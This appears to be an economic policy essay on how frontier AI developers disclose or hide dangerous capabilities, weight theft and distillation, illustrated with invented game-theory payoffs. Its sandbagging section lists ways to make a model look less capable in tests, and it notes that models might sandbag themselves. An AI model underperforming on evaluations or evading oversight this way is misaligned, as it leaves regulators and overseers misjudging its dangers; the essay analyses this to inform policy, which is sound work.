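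Suppose half of developers have no evidence about their model's danger level. Those with evidence of level 1 or 2 disclose it, and those with evidence of level 3 stay silent.

| Silent developers | Share of all developers | Average danger level |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 1/2 | 2 |
| Evidence of level 3 | 1/6 | 3 |

The government's estimate for a silent developer is therefore

(1/2 × 2 + 1/6 × 3) / (1/2 + 1/6) = 1.5 / 0.667 = 2.25.

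No developer wants to change its choice. A developer with evidence of level 2 discloses it because it would rather be rated 2 than 2.25, the government's estimate for silent developers. One with evidence of level 3 stays silent because it would rather be rated 2.25 than 3. Silence lowers the dangerous developer's rating by 0.75, but it also means that developers without evidence are rated 0.25 above the average danger level. If 90% of developers had evidence, the estimate for silent developers would rise to 2.75, so silence helps a dangerous developer more when more developers lack evidence.

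Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, works through a similar example for company managers. He adds that managers often clearly have the information, in which case the cost of disclosing it better explains their silence. The same is probably true of frontier developers and hacking, which the leading ones all test for. It is easier to believe that a developer has never tested for some rarer danger.

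*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that describing safeguards in detail could expose their weaknesses, and that disclosing how much computing power a developer devotes to internal AI research could make its competitors race.

Such costs don't always prevent unravelling. Suppose again that every developer has evidence, and that disclosing it is as bad for the developer as a rise of 0.4 in the government's estimate. A developer at level 2 still discloses, because the equivalent of 2.4 is better than the estimate of 2.5 it would get by staying silent. If the cost is 0.6, there are two equilibria. In one, the government expects level 2 to stay silent and estimates silent developers at 2.5, so level 2 stays silent because disclosing would be equivalent to 2.6. In the other, the government expects level 2 to disclose and estimates silent developers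 at 3, so level 2 discloses. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) makes both points in a more general model, where small costs may not prevent unravelling and equilibria with partial disclosure can exist beside it.

Unravelling is often incomplete in ordinary markets. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) cites research on nutrition labels, where makers of healthier foods disclosed voluntarily but others often did not, so the bad attributes of their foods stayed hidden until labels became mandatory.

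### Why dangerous capabilities fit the theory badly

Unravelling starts when the safest developer proves that its model is safe, but AI developers can't really do that. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), the science of evaluating frontier systems is still young, and people often discover unexpected capabilities only after deployment. A model may fail to write a working attack only because the testers prompted it badly.

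Suppose one model in three can write a certain kind of attack, and a test detects this ability in 60% of the models that have it. A clean result lowers the probability that a model has the ability from 33% to 17%. This is useful, but the developer of a harmless model still can't fully distinguish it from a dangerous one. Proving that a model is dangerous is much easier, since one working attack is enough, but that is what developers least want officials to believe.

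Developers can also choose which results to report. In Milgrom's model, a seller whose buyer can absorb only some of the data reports the most favourable items. The buyer isn't fooled, because he assumes that everything missing is no better than the worst item he has seen. But to do this he has to know how much is missing. If the developer of a dangerous model runs ten independent versions of the test above, it can expect about four clean results. Officials who see only those four and think there were no others will badly underestimate the danger. *When Life Gives You AI* warns that developers can select the results in their model cards (public summaries of a model's properties) in this way. If developers had to register tests before running them, officials would at least know how many results to expect.

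Where a seller can't prove quality, Grossman suggests a warranty against something the buyer can observe, such as a car breaking down. A developer could similarly promise to pay 50 if anyone demonstrates a forbidden ability within six months. A developer that thinks the chance of this is 2% would expect to pay 1 on average, while one that thinks it is 50% would expect to pay 25. If the promise would avert a control costing 10, only the first would make it. Grossman assumes, however, that the chance of a breakdown depends only on the product's quality. The chance that someone finds a dangerous ability also depends on how hard people look, and no developer could pay for a sufficiently large disaster.

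### When customers hear the same news

If customers also see what a developer tells the government, the developer has a reason to look capable as well as harmless. Smith describes work by Alfred Wagenhofer on firms whose good news might provoke a harmful response from someone else. In some equilibria, these firms disclose only moderately good news.

The same can happen with a frontier model. Suppose 40% of models have capability level 1, 40% have level 2 and 20% have level 3. Customers pay 2 for each level they think a model has, and the government imposes a control that costs the developer 4 if it estimates the model's level is above 2.5. If developers of level 1 and level 3 models don't disclose their levels, those models average level 1.67, so customers pay 3.3 for each and the government doesn't impose the control.

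| Capability level | Payoff from disclosing | Payoff from silence | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3.3 | Stay silent |
| 2 | 4 | 3.3 | Disclose |
| 3 | 6 − 4 = 2 | 3.3 | Stay silent |

The developers that stay silent are those with the weakest models and those with the strongest, so officials can't treat silence simply as a sign of danger. Developers could still stay silent if they had a private channel to the government, but the channel would remove one legitimate excuse, that disclosing a weakness to officials also means disclosing it to customers and competitors.

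### The incentive not to test

A government might respond by requiring developers to disclose what they find, but developers can choose not to test. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, conclude, paradoxically, that a seller will fail to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory.

The three danger levels show why. Suppose disclosure is voluntary and the government estimates a silent developer's danger level at 2.25, as in Dye's case. A developer that tests secretly can disclose a result of 1 or 2 and hide a 3, so testing lowers the government's average estimate from 2.25 to (1 + 2 + 2.25)/3, or 1.75. Suppose instead that the law requires disclosure and the government enforces it perfectly. The government can then infer from silence that a developer has not tested, so it estimates that developer's level at 2. Testing also gives an average of 2, because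 the developer must report every result. The developer therefore gains nothing from testing, and even a small testing cost gives it a reason not to test.

Steven Shavell argues in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994) that sellers who can hide bad results may have too much reason to gather information, because they profit from good news without suffering from bad news. Excessive information gathering is less of a problem for dangerous models, since the public benefits when someone discovers the danger. Dahm, González and Porteiro find in *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (2018) that when the government may catch and fine firms for concealment, stricter enforcement reduces selective reporting but also discourages firms from looking for information.

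Developers have a stronger incentive not to test if the government acts only above some level of concern. Suppose it imposes a control that costs the developer 40 when its estimate exceeds 2.5. It estimates an untested model at 2, so a developer that doesn't test avoids the control. A developer that tests and must disclose the result has a one in three chance of finding a 3, so its expected loss is 13.3. If the government instead treats every untested model as level 3, a developer that doesn't test loses 40, so it tests. A disclosure duty therefore works much better if untested models can't be sold.

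Leading developers test their models even without such a rule, because they need to find faults and tell customers what the models can do. They are more likely to skip one awkward test than to stop testing. Hidden testing may sometimes even help the government. Herresthal, an economist at the University of Bonn, compares hidden and observable testing when the decision maker has a higher safety standard than the firm. If the decision maker is already inclined to keep the product, hidden testing helps the firm. It also helps the decision maker if the two disagree strongly about safety, but harms the decision maker if they disagree only a little. A government would need to know how much it and the developer disagreed to tell which case applied.

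### The ratchet effect

A developer that discloses something today must also consider how the government will use the information next year. In *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (1980), Martin Weitzman studied managers whose superiors base future targets partly on current performance. Managers who exceed this year's target get a harder one next year, so they have a reason to hold back. Xavier Freixas, Roger Guesnerie and Jean Tirole, in *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (1985), analysed a planner that learns about a firm from its performance and can't commit to ignoring what it has learned.

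Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 could lead officials to expect the next model to block bypasses just as reliably, even if it then refuses harmless requests more often. Similarly, if a developer shows officials that its model is better at hacking than they thought, they may lower the threshold for reviewing all its later models.

Suppose candour raises a developer's payoff by 2 now, through a faster review, but tighter limits then reduce its payoff by 1 on every later model. If it values each model at a fraction *d* of the one before, the later losses add up to *d*/(1 − *d*). The developer is candid only if *d* is at most 2/3. At 0.8, the later losses are 4, twice the gain. Caring more about the future therefore gives a developer more reason to hide things, whereas in the waiting game it gave a developer more reason to cooperate.

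The government could promise not to tighten the limits for a while. If *d* is 0.8, the promise would have to cover the next four models to reduce the later losses below 2, which is a long time in a field where capabilities change within months. The government could instead base the limits on results from the whole industry, so that one developer's candour affects its own limits less. But with only a handful of frontier developers, each would still have considerable influence on the average.

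### Sandbagging

Sandbagging means deliberately making a model look less capable in a test than it is. Here the developer does this to avoid a restriction, though researchers also worry about models doing it themselves.

A developer can understate what its model can do without falsifying any results. Suppose a model succeeds at writing an attack in 2% of attempts. Ten attempts have only an 18% chance of revealing the ability, while 200 attempts have a 98% chance. A developer that stops after ten failed attempts can truthfully report that the model failed. It could also give the model poor instructions, withhold useful software tools or submit an earlier version for testing. An outsider would struggle to tell any of these from ordinary haste.

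Sandbagging is risky if the model will be released, because customers and researchers will soon make far more than 200 attempts. If avoiding a review raises the developer's payoff by 3 and a later control would lower it by 40, as in the June bargaining game, sandbagging is worthwhile only if the chance of discovery and punishment is below 7.5%. The developer also can't advertise an ability it has hidden from officials. Neither restraint applies to a model that only the developer's own staff use, so sandbagging is most plausible for models the developer doesn't plan to sell.

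### Tests by governments, auditors and competitors

A government can test models itself instead of relying on the developer's results. To do this well, it needs the version that the developer will use or sell, access without the public safeguards, and enough experts and computing power to make many attempts. Its tests also affect what developers choose to disclose. *Optimal Testing in Disclosure Games* (Lichtig and Mass, 2024) models a receiver (here, the government) that can run a limited test, which the sender (the developer) knows about before deciding what to disclose. The most informative test would be deterministic, but the receiver does better with some randomness because the test also affects the sender's incentive to disclose.

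Competitors may look harder for faults than officials do. Plambeck and Taylor (2015), in *Testing by Competitors in Enforcement of Product Standards*, note that firms want regulators to block competing products and so have a reason to test them. When the regulator does its own testing, competitors test less, and firms may even try less hard to comply. In some industries, particularly those with a moderate number of strong brands, the regulator can rely on competitors for evidence and only verify it.

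The Amazon researchers' discovery of the Fable 5 bypass shows that outside testing is valuable. The argument that followed shows that testers' claims also need to be verified, since a competitor has an obvious reason to exaggerate and a government without its own experts could not settle such a dispute. Competitors also can't test a model before its developer gives them access.

Outside auditors can get that access earlier. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) examines how much evaluators who work inside a developer should publish. Developers may be more willing to admit evaluators who publish nothing, but then outsiders can't judge the review, and the developer faces no public pressure to fix the problems found. Standard ratings would let readers compare developers whose assessments are similar enough. If the evaluators publish a fuller report, they could give the developer limited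 time to point out errors and request redactions, while keeping control of the text.

Who chooses the test also matters. In *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019) find that sellers who choose what information to generate tend towards simple pass/fail certificates, and that a planner could improve matters by raising the standard for certification. Officials would learn from a pass that a model was below their threshold, but not whether the next version was likely to cross it. So when a developer hires an auditor, someone else needs to tell the auditor what to measure.

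### Penalties, safe harbours and whistleblowers

To deter concealment, a penalty must be larger when the chance of detection is smaller. In the three-level example, suppose all other developers disclose what they know, so that the government's estimate for silence is 2. A developer that conceals a level 3 result faces a chance *t* of detection, after which the government learns the true level and imposes a fine *F*, measured in the same units as its estimate. Disclosure is at least as good as concealment when

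*F* ≥ (1 − *t*)/*t*.

The fine for concealment needs to be 1 if the government detects half of all cases, but 9 if it detects a tenth. The government also needs to require testing, since the developer could otherwise avoid the fine by remaining ignorant.

Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested that a safe harbour protecting developers from liability could encourage them to report risks early. They also supported sharing general findings widely and reserving detailed scenarios for trusted technical bodies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* mentions a different kind of safe harbour, which protects good-faith outside testers from lawsuits and losing their accounts.

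Too much protection for developers would defeat its purpose. If there were no fine and the government treated a silent developer's model as level 2, a developer with a level 3 model would need a concession worth at least 1 to disclose. If that concession were easier market access, the government would have to treat the most dangerous model like an average one. It would do better to offer immunity from fines for the reported flaw, or quick help in fixing it, while still restricting the model if necessary. The promise would also have to bind every agency, including the Commerce Department.

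Whistleblower protection works differently, because employees may know about results that their employer has concealed. Suppose employees report half of all concealed level 3 results. The government's estimate for developers that are still silent falls from 2.25 to 2.14, because fewer of them are hiding a level 3 result. Successful concealment therefore becomes slightly more rewarding. But the average estimate for a developer that conceals, whether or not it is reported, is now about 2.57, so choosing to conceal becomes less attractive. Schaefer (2022) finds the same two opposing effects in a model of company managers and leaks, and concludes that more frequent leaks have an ambiguous effect on disclosure. Penalizing the developer after a successful report would strengthen the deterrent.

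Journalists and other commentators can investigate too. Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, study them in a game with developers, regulators and users, in which players gradually copy strategies that do well. A commentator can pay to investigate a developer or simply guess whether its product is safe. If users follow commentators' advice, investigating does better than guessing when

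*c* < *w*(*b* + *r*),

where *c* is the cost of investigating, *w* is the chance that a guess is wrong, *b* is the reputational gain from being right and *r* is the loss from being wrong. With *w* at 0.5 and *r* at 1, an investigation that costs 0.5 is worthwhile if being right brings any gain at all. One that costs 5 is worthwhile only if the gain is above 9.

When commentators investigate developers accurately, developers in the game build safe products even without effective regulation, and regulators stop investing in their own checks. Relying on commentators would be a poor way to supervise frontier models, because Balabanova and colleagues assume that an investigation always reveals the truth, and a journalist can't test a model that the developer hasn't released. The cost of investigating is then very high unless an employee or auditor is willing and able to talk. The researchers treat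 this cost as crucial and recommend that both developers and regulators be more transparent.

### What developers have disclosed since June

Some commentators expected the June order to make developers less open. In his June post on Marginal Revolution, Cowen listed "reticent, quiet CEOs" among those rising in status. He offered no evidence that executives had already become quieter.

The prediction of sandbagging has even less evidence behind it. The line "sandbagging is the meta" in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* (July 2026) comes from the caption of an invented graph in a fictional scenario about a future Chinese model. "The meta" is gamers' slang for the strategy that currently works best. Outside the fictional scenarios, one contributor points out that everyone with the expertise to brief China's government also has a stake in the AI race. Another thinks that Chinese developers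 would probably tell regulators about a dangerous capability before release, because they would fear a crackdown if they didn't.

OpenAI's conduct is some evidence against the prediction that developers will stay silent. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the "Critical" level for hacking on the company's own scale. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, it placed the model at that level, the first model to which it had given that rating. OpenAI would hardly have volunteered this if it had only wanted officials to think the model harmless. The August statement also put the burden of proof on showing that the model was safe, since OpenAI did not treat the lack of a definite finding as evidence that the ability was absent.

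But OpenAI may have had several reasons to be candid. Officials surely knew that it had tested the model's hacking ability, so silence would have looked suspicious. Customers who defend computer systems may have wanted the most capable model, and outsiders would have discovered much of what it could do after release anyway. Smith notes that company managers disclose bad news more often than the standard disclosure models can explain, perhaps because they want a reputation for candour or fear lawsuits over late disclosure. AI developers might have the same motives.

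The designation is also a single case. If a candid developer would certainly have made the announcement and a calculating one would have made it half the time, the announcement only doubles the odds that OpenAI is candid. It isn't evidence about other developers, or about abilities that OpenAI didn't report. And if a developer had successfully concealed an ability, it wouldn't appear in the public record.

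None of these sources measures whether system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, changed after June. A researcher could count the hacking tests in each card and the attempts per test, then compare those counts with the counts for abilities that officials don't worry about. Fewer reported hacking tests might mean that developers were testing less or disclosing less. If developers were sandbagging, their own hacking scores would fall further below independent testers' scores for the same models after June.

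## Theft, copying and leaks under restriction

When officials learn what a model can do and restrict it, they change what others could gain by stealing or copying it. A restricted model can leak in four ways.

| Channel | Who decides | What it yields | Does a restriction close it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | The thief, and the developer through its security | The whole model, permanently, with safeguards the thief can remove | No, and it makes the weights more valuable to those it excludes |
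| Distillation through a hosted service | A competing developer, and the developer that sells access | Answers to train on, which pass on some of the model's abilities | Largely, if outsiders really lose access |
| Resale of access | Customers and brokers | Use of the model until the developer closes the account | No, and excluded buyers will pay more |
| Disclosure by insiders | Employees and contractors | Training methods, unpublished results, perhaps passwords or weights | No, unless fewer people inside have access |

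Someone who steals a model's weights needs only enough chips to run it, whereas a developer that distils the model needs its own model to train. The developer also copies only the abilities it thinks to ask about. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, argues that effective distillation requires a minimum amount of computing power, so tighter chip controls would hinder distillation too.

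Resale also keeps distillation going, because a company that can't open an account can buy answers from someone who has one. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns*. A grey market in access to Claude therefore existed before the government restricted any model.

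### A contest over the weights

Suppose a rival state puts effort *x* into stealing a model's weights and the developer spends *y* on protecting them. The chance of theft is *x*/(*x* + *y*). The weights are worth *V* to the thief, and the developer loses *L* if they are stolen. Each side spends more until one more unit of spending brings it exactly one unit of benefit, which happens when

*x* = *V*²*L*/(*V* + *L*)² and *y* = *VL*²/(*V* + *L*)².

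The chance of theft is then *V*/(*V* + *L*).

In this invented example, the full model is worth 30 to the rival. While the model is on sale, the rival can distil a copy worth 20, so stealing the weights would add only 10. A restriction that ends distillation raises the gain from stealing them to 30. The developer loses 30 from theft in both cases.

| | Prize | Thief's effort | Developer's security | Chance of theft |
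|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model on sale | 10 | 1.9 | 5.6 | 25% |
| Access restricted | 30 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 50% |

The restriction ends distillation but quadruples the effort put into theft. Although the developer responds by spending a third more on security, the chance of theft still doubles.

The restriction still leaves the rival worse off, because the expected value of its capabilities falls from 22.5 (a copy worth 20 plus a one in four chance of another 10) to 15. But the rival is now twice as likely to hold the weights themselves. If stolen weights would do the public 90 units of harm, the expected harm from theft rises from 22.5 to 45. The restriction reduces total expected harm to the public only if a distilled copy would have done more than 30 units of harm.

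A restriction can also give the developer less reason to guard the model. If the developer can no longer sell in the rival's market, a stolen copy there takes fewer customers from it. If its loss from a theft fell from 30 to 20 as a result, the developer would cut its security spending to 4.8, and the chance of theft would rise to 60%.

Insiders face a similar calculation. An employee who would lose 10 if caught, and who thinks there is a 20% chance of being caught, has a financial reason to accept any offer above 2. If the rival pays up to a tenth of what the weights are worth to it, the restriction raises its best offer from 1 to 3, which is above the employee's minimum.

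All of this assumes that the thief can increase its effort. A spy agency that is already trying as hard as it can won't try harder because the reward has grown. The best evidence that effort rises with the reward concerns distillation. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying*, Anthropic said that the Chinese developer MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. This is Anthropic's account of its own logs, and it does not show that spies react the same way.

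### Why the developer spends too little

The developer in this contest ignores the public's loss of 90. In Commey's model, a private developer's payoff is its profit minus some share of the harm. The developer's security spending in this contest depends heavily on that share.

| What the developer counts | Security | Chance of theft | Total expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own loss (30) | 7.5 | 50% | 67.5 |
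| Its own loss and a third of the public's (60) | 13.3 | 33% | 53.3 |
| Its own loss and all of the public's (120) | 19.2 | 20% | 43.2 |

The last column is the sum of the developer's expected loss, the public's expected loss and the security spending. Counting the public's loss in full more than doubles the spending but reduces the total by over a third, partly because the thief tries less hard against a better-protected target.

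Liability could make the developer take the public's loss into account, provided that courts can trace a stolen copy to its source and the developer can afford to pay. If victims could prove their case only a third of the time, the developer would choose the option in the middle row. The actual share may be even lower, because a spy agency that steals weights has no reason to announce it.

If a licence depends on meeting a security standard set in advance, the government can enforce it without anyone having to trace a theft. In this model, the thief gives up completely if it sees that the developer has spent 30 on security. Spending that much leaves the developer only 7.5 worse off than it would be without the condition, because it no longer expects to lose 15 to theft. The developer will therefore meet the standard if the licence is worth more than 7.5 to it.

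No realistic security budget eliminates the risk of theft, and officials can check a developer's procedures more easily than they can tell whether those procedures would stop a foreign intelligence service. The June settlement did not require a level of protection for model weights, since none of Anthropic's four published commitments set one.

### Closing one channel

A rival with a limited number of skilled people must divide them among channels. Suppose it has 14 units of effort, and effort *e* yields a return of 3√*e* through its own accounts, 2√*e* through resellers and √*e* through theft, so returns diminish in each channel. The table shows the best division before and after the developer blocks the rival's own accounts.

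| Channel | Effort before | Gain before | Effort after | Gain after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own accounts | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Resellers | 4 | 4 | 11.2 | 6.7 |
| Theft | 1 | 1 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| Total | 14 | 14 | 14 | 8.4 |

The blocked channel brought in 9, but closing it reduces the total by only 5.6 because the rival moves its people to other channels. A developer that measured success by the traffic it blocked would therefore overestimate the benefit by about 60%. The rival shifts effort this way only because its staff is limited. If it could hire freely and its gains from one channel didn't affect the value of the others, it would already have put the right amount of effort into each, so closing one wouldn't change its effort in the rest.

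In July, Michael Kratsios, the US president's chief science adviser, said that Moonshot AI had built a platform that switched quickly between methods of access to avoid detection (Gokce 2026, *China says AI progress driven by 'self-reliance'*).

Blocking accounts also affects honest customers. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists signs of distillation that US agencies told developers to look for, including round-the-clock use and new subscriptions that quickly reach their limits. A company running AI agents overnight could look much the same. Suppose one account in 1,000 is used for distillation, and a detector catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the others. Out of 100,000 accounts, it would flag 90 distillers and 999 honest customers, so about 92% of flagged accounts would belong to honest customers. The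 agencies recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive. With this detector, most of the altered answers would go to honest customers, who might be using them to repair software.

### A wider circle of approved users

Each approved recipient adds some risk of a leak, as each partner does in the Mythos calibration. If each of 50 recipients has an independent 1% chance of a leak over a year, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 39%. With 200 recipients, it is about 87%. To keep the risk at 39% with 200 recipients, the developer would have to reduce each recipient's chance to about 0.25%.

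Each additional recipient adds less risk than the one before, because a leak may already have happened. The first adds one percentage point, the fifty-first about 0.6 and the two-hundredth about 0.14. Once many recipients have access, excluding one more hospital therefore does little to prevent a leak.

One careless recipient can add more risk than many careful ones. If each of 50 recipients independently has a 1% chance of a leak, the chance of at least one leak is 39%. Raising one recipient's chance to 20% raises the total to 51%. A recipient's risk also includes its suppliers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who obtained a company's AI access keys through its software suppliers and used one of them for about three weeks. These totals are too high if the recipients share the same risk. If the only weak point were a cloud service that all 50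 used, and it had a 1% chance of a leak, the total would be 1% regardless of the number of recipients.

Commey estimates how often defenders finish before adversaries get a substitute, but he leaves out leaks by selected recipients. Because the rates for separate routes sum, fifty recipients, each with a 1% chance of leaking per year, would add about 0.50 to the adversaries' baseline rate of 0.95. The chance that defenders finish first within his 1.72-year period would then fall from 72% to 63%, and with 200 recipients it would fall to 46%. These figures overstate the damage when the developer hosts the model, since a leaked account stops working once the developer closes it.

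### The accusations of distillation

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI had made similar accusations to lawmakers earlier that month, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giants accuse Chinese rivals of mass data theft* (2026). By September, Anthropic had attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to the Chinese technology group Alibaba, according to CNA's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). It attributed more than 23 million in the same months to Moonshot, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*.

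The US government made its own accusation on 8 September in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory from the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US cyber defence agency. The advisory says that distillation is the core of the development strategy at DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

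China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation baseless the next day. Its statement, translated in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026), describes distillation as a neutral method that American companies also use. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry adds that some American companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models. Moonshot declined to comment, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*.

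The two sides disagree more about the scale and legitimacy of the distillation than about the technique itself. The ministry rejects the charge of "industrial-scale" copying but defends distillation. Its point about the law has some merit. Anthropic says the campaigns broke its terms of service, but in May it asked Congress to clarify that such attacks are illegal, which suggests that current law is unclear.

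Anthropic has the most detailed evidence. It says it identified the companies from internet addresses, data attached to requests, infrastructure patterns and reports from industry partners. Outsiders can't check its logs, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and wants tighter controls on China. The critics are not neutral either. In June the state-linked *Global Times* quoted Tian Feng, who called the accusations a way of kicking away the ladder (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Tian used to run a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused in September.

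The official advisory adds authority but little that outsiders can verify. Global Times' *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* objects that the advisory provided no evidence. The advisory's passages on DeepSeek and Moonshot list models and abilities without explaining how the agencies got this information. The advisory also says that DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, months after R1. Later versions of R1 and V3 might explain part of this mismatch. Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that anyone may download, so Moonshot would not have needed secret access to use it.

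The advisory also says that Moonshot extracted significant data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. The June shutdown left Moonshot only two or three weeks of access to Fable 5 before it announced Kimi K3. That was enough time to refine a nearly finished model but hardly enough to build one. Anthropic's September report gives the allegation some support, since it mentions one case of distillation involving its newest class of models. If the allegation is true, the shutdown did not prevent copying but roughly halved the time Moonshot had for it.

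Large-scale attempts to collect Claude's answers probably took place, because Anthropic's account is specific and OpenAI made a similar complaint. How much the Chinese models gained from them is unknown. The number of exchanges is a poor measure of that gain, because Anthropic says Moonshot passed its own customers' requests to Claude and displayed the answers as Kimi's. Some of the 23 million exchanges would therefore have served customers as well as providing training data.

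In February, Anthropic announced better detection and stricter identity checks for risky accounts, but it still counted 151 million exchanges from Alibaba in the following months. The increase could reflect more copying, better detection, or both. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, doubts that the United States can stop the practice. The June export control was unlikely to stop it because Anthropic's older models stayed on sale throughout.

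All of this evidence concerns accounts. Outsiders have a harder time judging how well developers protect their weights, because publishing a weakness helps thieves and successful thieves don't disclose what they took.

### The reported access to Mythos

Shortly after the order of 12 June, a person familiar with the matter told Semafor that the White House had acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* says it was unclear which organisation had accessed the model, how it did so, or how the White House found out. The claim rests on one unnamed source, and nothing published establishes that the access took place.

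David Sacks gave a different reason in public, saying that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix a jailbreak of Fable 5 that Amodei did not consider serious. The two explanations are compatible, since the source described the suspicion as only part of the reason. An administration might also prefer to discuss a jailbreak publicly rather than reveal what its intelligence services knew.

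Anthropic's September report says that only one of its misuse cases, the distillation case, involved Fable or Mythos-class models. This is slight evidence against the story, but the report covers only activity that Anthropic detected and chose to describe. It might omit an intruder who used Mythos quietly, or someone at an approved organisation who shared access.

If the story is true, the right response depends on how access was gained. A shorter list of approved users would have helped if a recipient had shared its access, and Lutnick's second letter did limit Mythos 5 to listed users. If outsiders had taken over an approved user's account, better identity checks would have helped more than a nationality rule. If someone had stolen the weights, neither letter could have undone the theft.

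## How a rival state responds

A rival state that loses access to a model can try to steal or copy it, speed up its own development, or release its own models openly to win the users who were shut out. It can also restrict its own models, hide their progress, or negotiate. It can combine these responses, for example by publishing this year's model while keeping quiet about next year's.

### The two-state game

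Suppose states A and B each have a strong model. Each can restrict its model to its own people or open it to the world. As before, the payoffs are invented.

| | B restricts | B opens |
|---|---|---|
| **A restricts** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets *b* |
| **A opens** | A gets *b*, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A state that restricts alone gets 0 because it loses its foreign customers while attackers use the other state's model. If *b* is 4, the game is the same as the two developers' waiting game, so both states open and get 1 each.

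But publishing a strong model also arms people who might attack the state that published it. Suppose this lowers *b* to 2. There are then two equilibria, mutual restriction and mutual opening, as in the waiting game with a smaller reward for releasing alone. We can't tell from the game alone which will happen.

When *b* is 2, each state's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If A thinks B will restrict with probability *q*, restricting gives A an expected payoff of 3*q* and opening gives it 2*q* + (1 − *q*), so A restricts when *q* is at least 1/2. When *b* is 2.5, *q* must be at least 2/3. Once *b* exceeds 3, A opens whatever it expects B to do.

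When one state restricts first and its rival can see the restriction in force, the rival doesn't have to trust it to restrict. The rival gets 3 if it restricts too and *b* if it opens, so it restricts if *b* is below 3. If the first mover opens, the rival opens too and each gets 1. If the first mover restricts, it gets 3 when the rival follows and 0 otherwise. A first mover that doesn't know the rival's *b* therefore does better on average by restricting if the chance that *b* is below 3 is greater than one in three.

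People disagree about how China will respond to American restrictions largely because they disagree about China's *b*. Trivium China (2026), a research firm, sets out both sides. Cutting off foreign access could badly damage China's competitiveness, because foreigners choose its models for being cheap and good enough. But if a Chinese developer published a model as strong as Mythos, Americans without access to the best American models could use it to attack China, or to attack other countries, which might then blame Beijing. Semafor's *China mulls curbing foreign access to its AI models* adds that cutting off access would also hurt China diplomatically, since Beijing has been offering its open models to poorer countries as a development tool.

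These losses and gains change as models improve. A weak model attracts users and gives attackers little help, while a very strong one might help attackers more than it helps China's reputation. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in The News' *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models*, expects that China will have to face the fact that some models will become dangerous. It could therefore be sensible for the same government to open one model and restrict a later, stronger one.

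It could also offer a model only as a hosted service. Suppose publishing the weights wins users worth 5 but arms attackers who do 3 units of harm, so *b* is 2. If a hosted service keeps users worth 4.5 and closes enough suspicious accounts to reduce the harm to 1, the payoff is 3.5, which is more than the 3 from mutual restriction. A state in this position would stop publishing weights but keep selling access, so the other state would not get the mutual restriction it hoped for.

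### What racers know about each other

A state that speeds up may also take fewer safety precautions. *Racing to the precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2016) models teams racing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first, and its AI avoids disaster with a probability equal to the team's safety level. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and the others get 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If there is a disaster, everyone gets 0.

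Suppose there are two teams and both know that the leader's capability is higher by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the laggard can overtake it only by choosing a level just below *s* − Δ. Overtaking gives the laggard about *s* − Δ, and losing gives it *s*(1 − *e*). The leader therefore picks the highest level at which overtaking doesn't pay, which is

*s* = Δ/*e*,

or 1 if Δ is larger than *e*. A leader that is ahead by 0.8 at full enmity (*e* = 1) runs a 20% risk of disaster. One that is ahead by 0.1 runs a 90% risk.

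The table gives the average risk for two teams at full enmity, when capabilities are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

| What each team knows | Average safety of the winner | Average risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, not even its own capability | 1/2 | 50% |
| Its own capability | 1/3 | 67% |
| Both capabilities | 1/3 | 67% |

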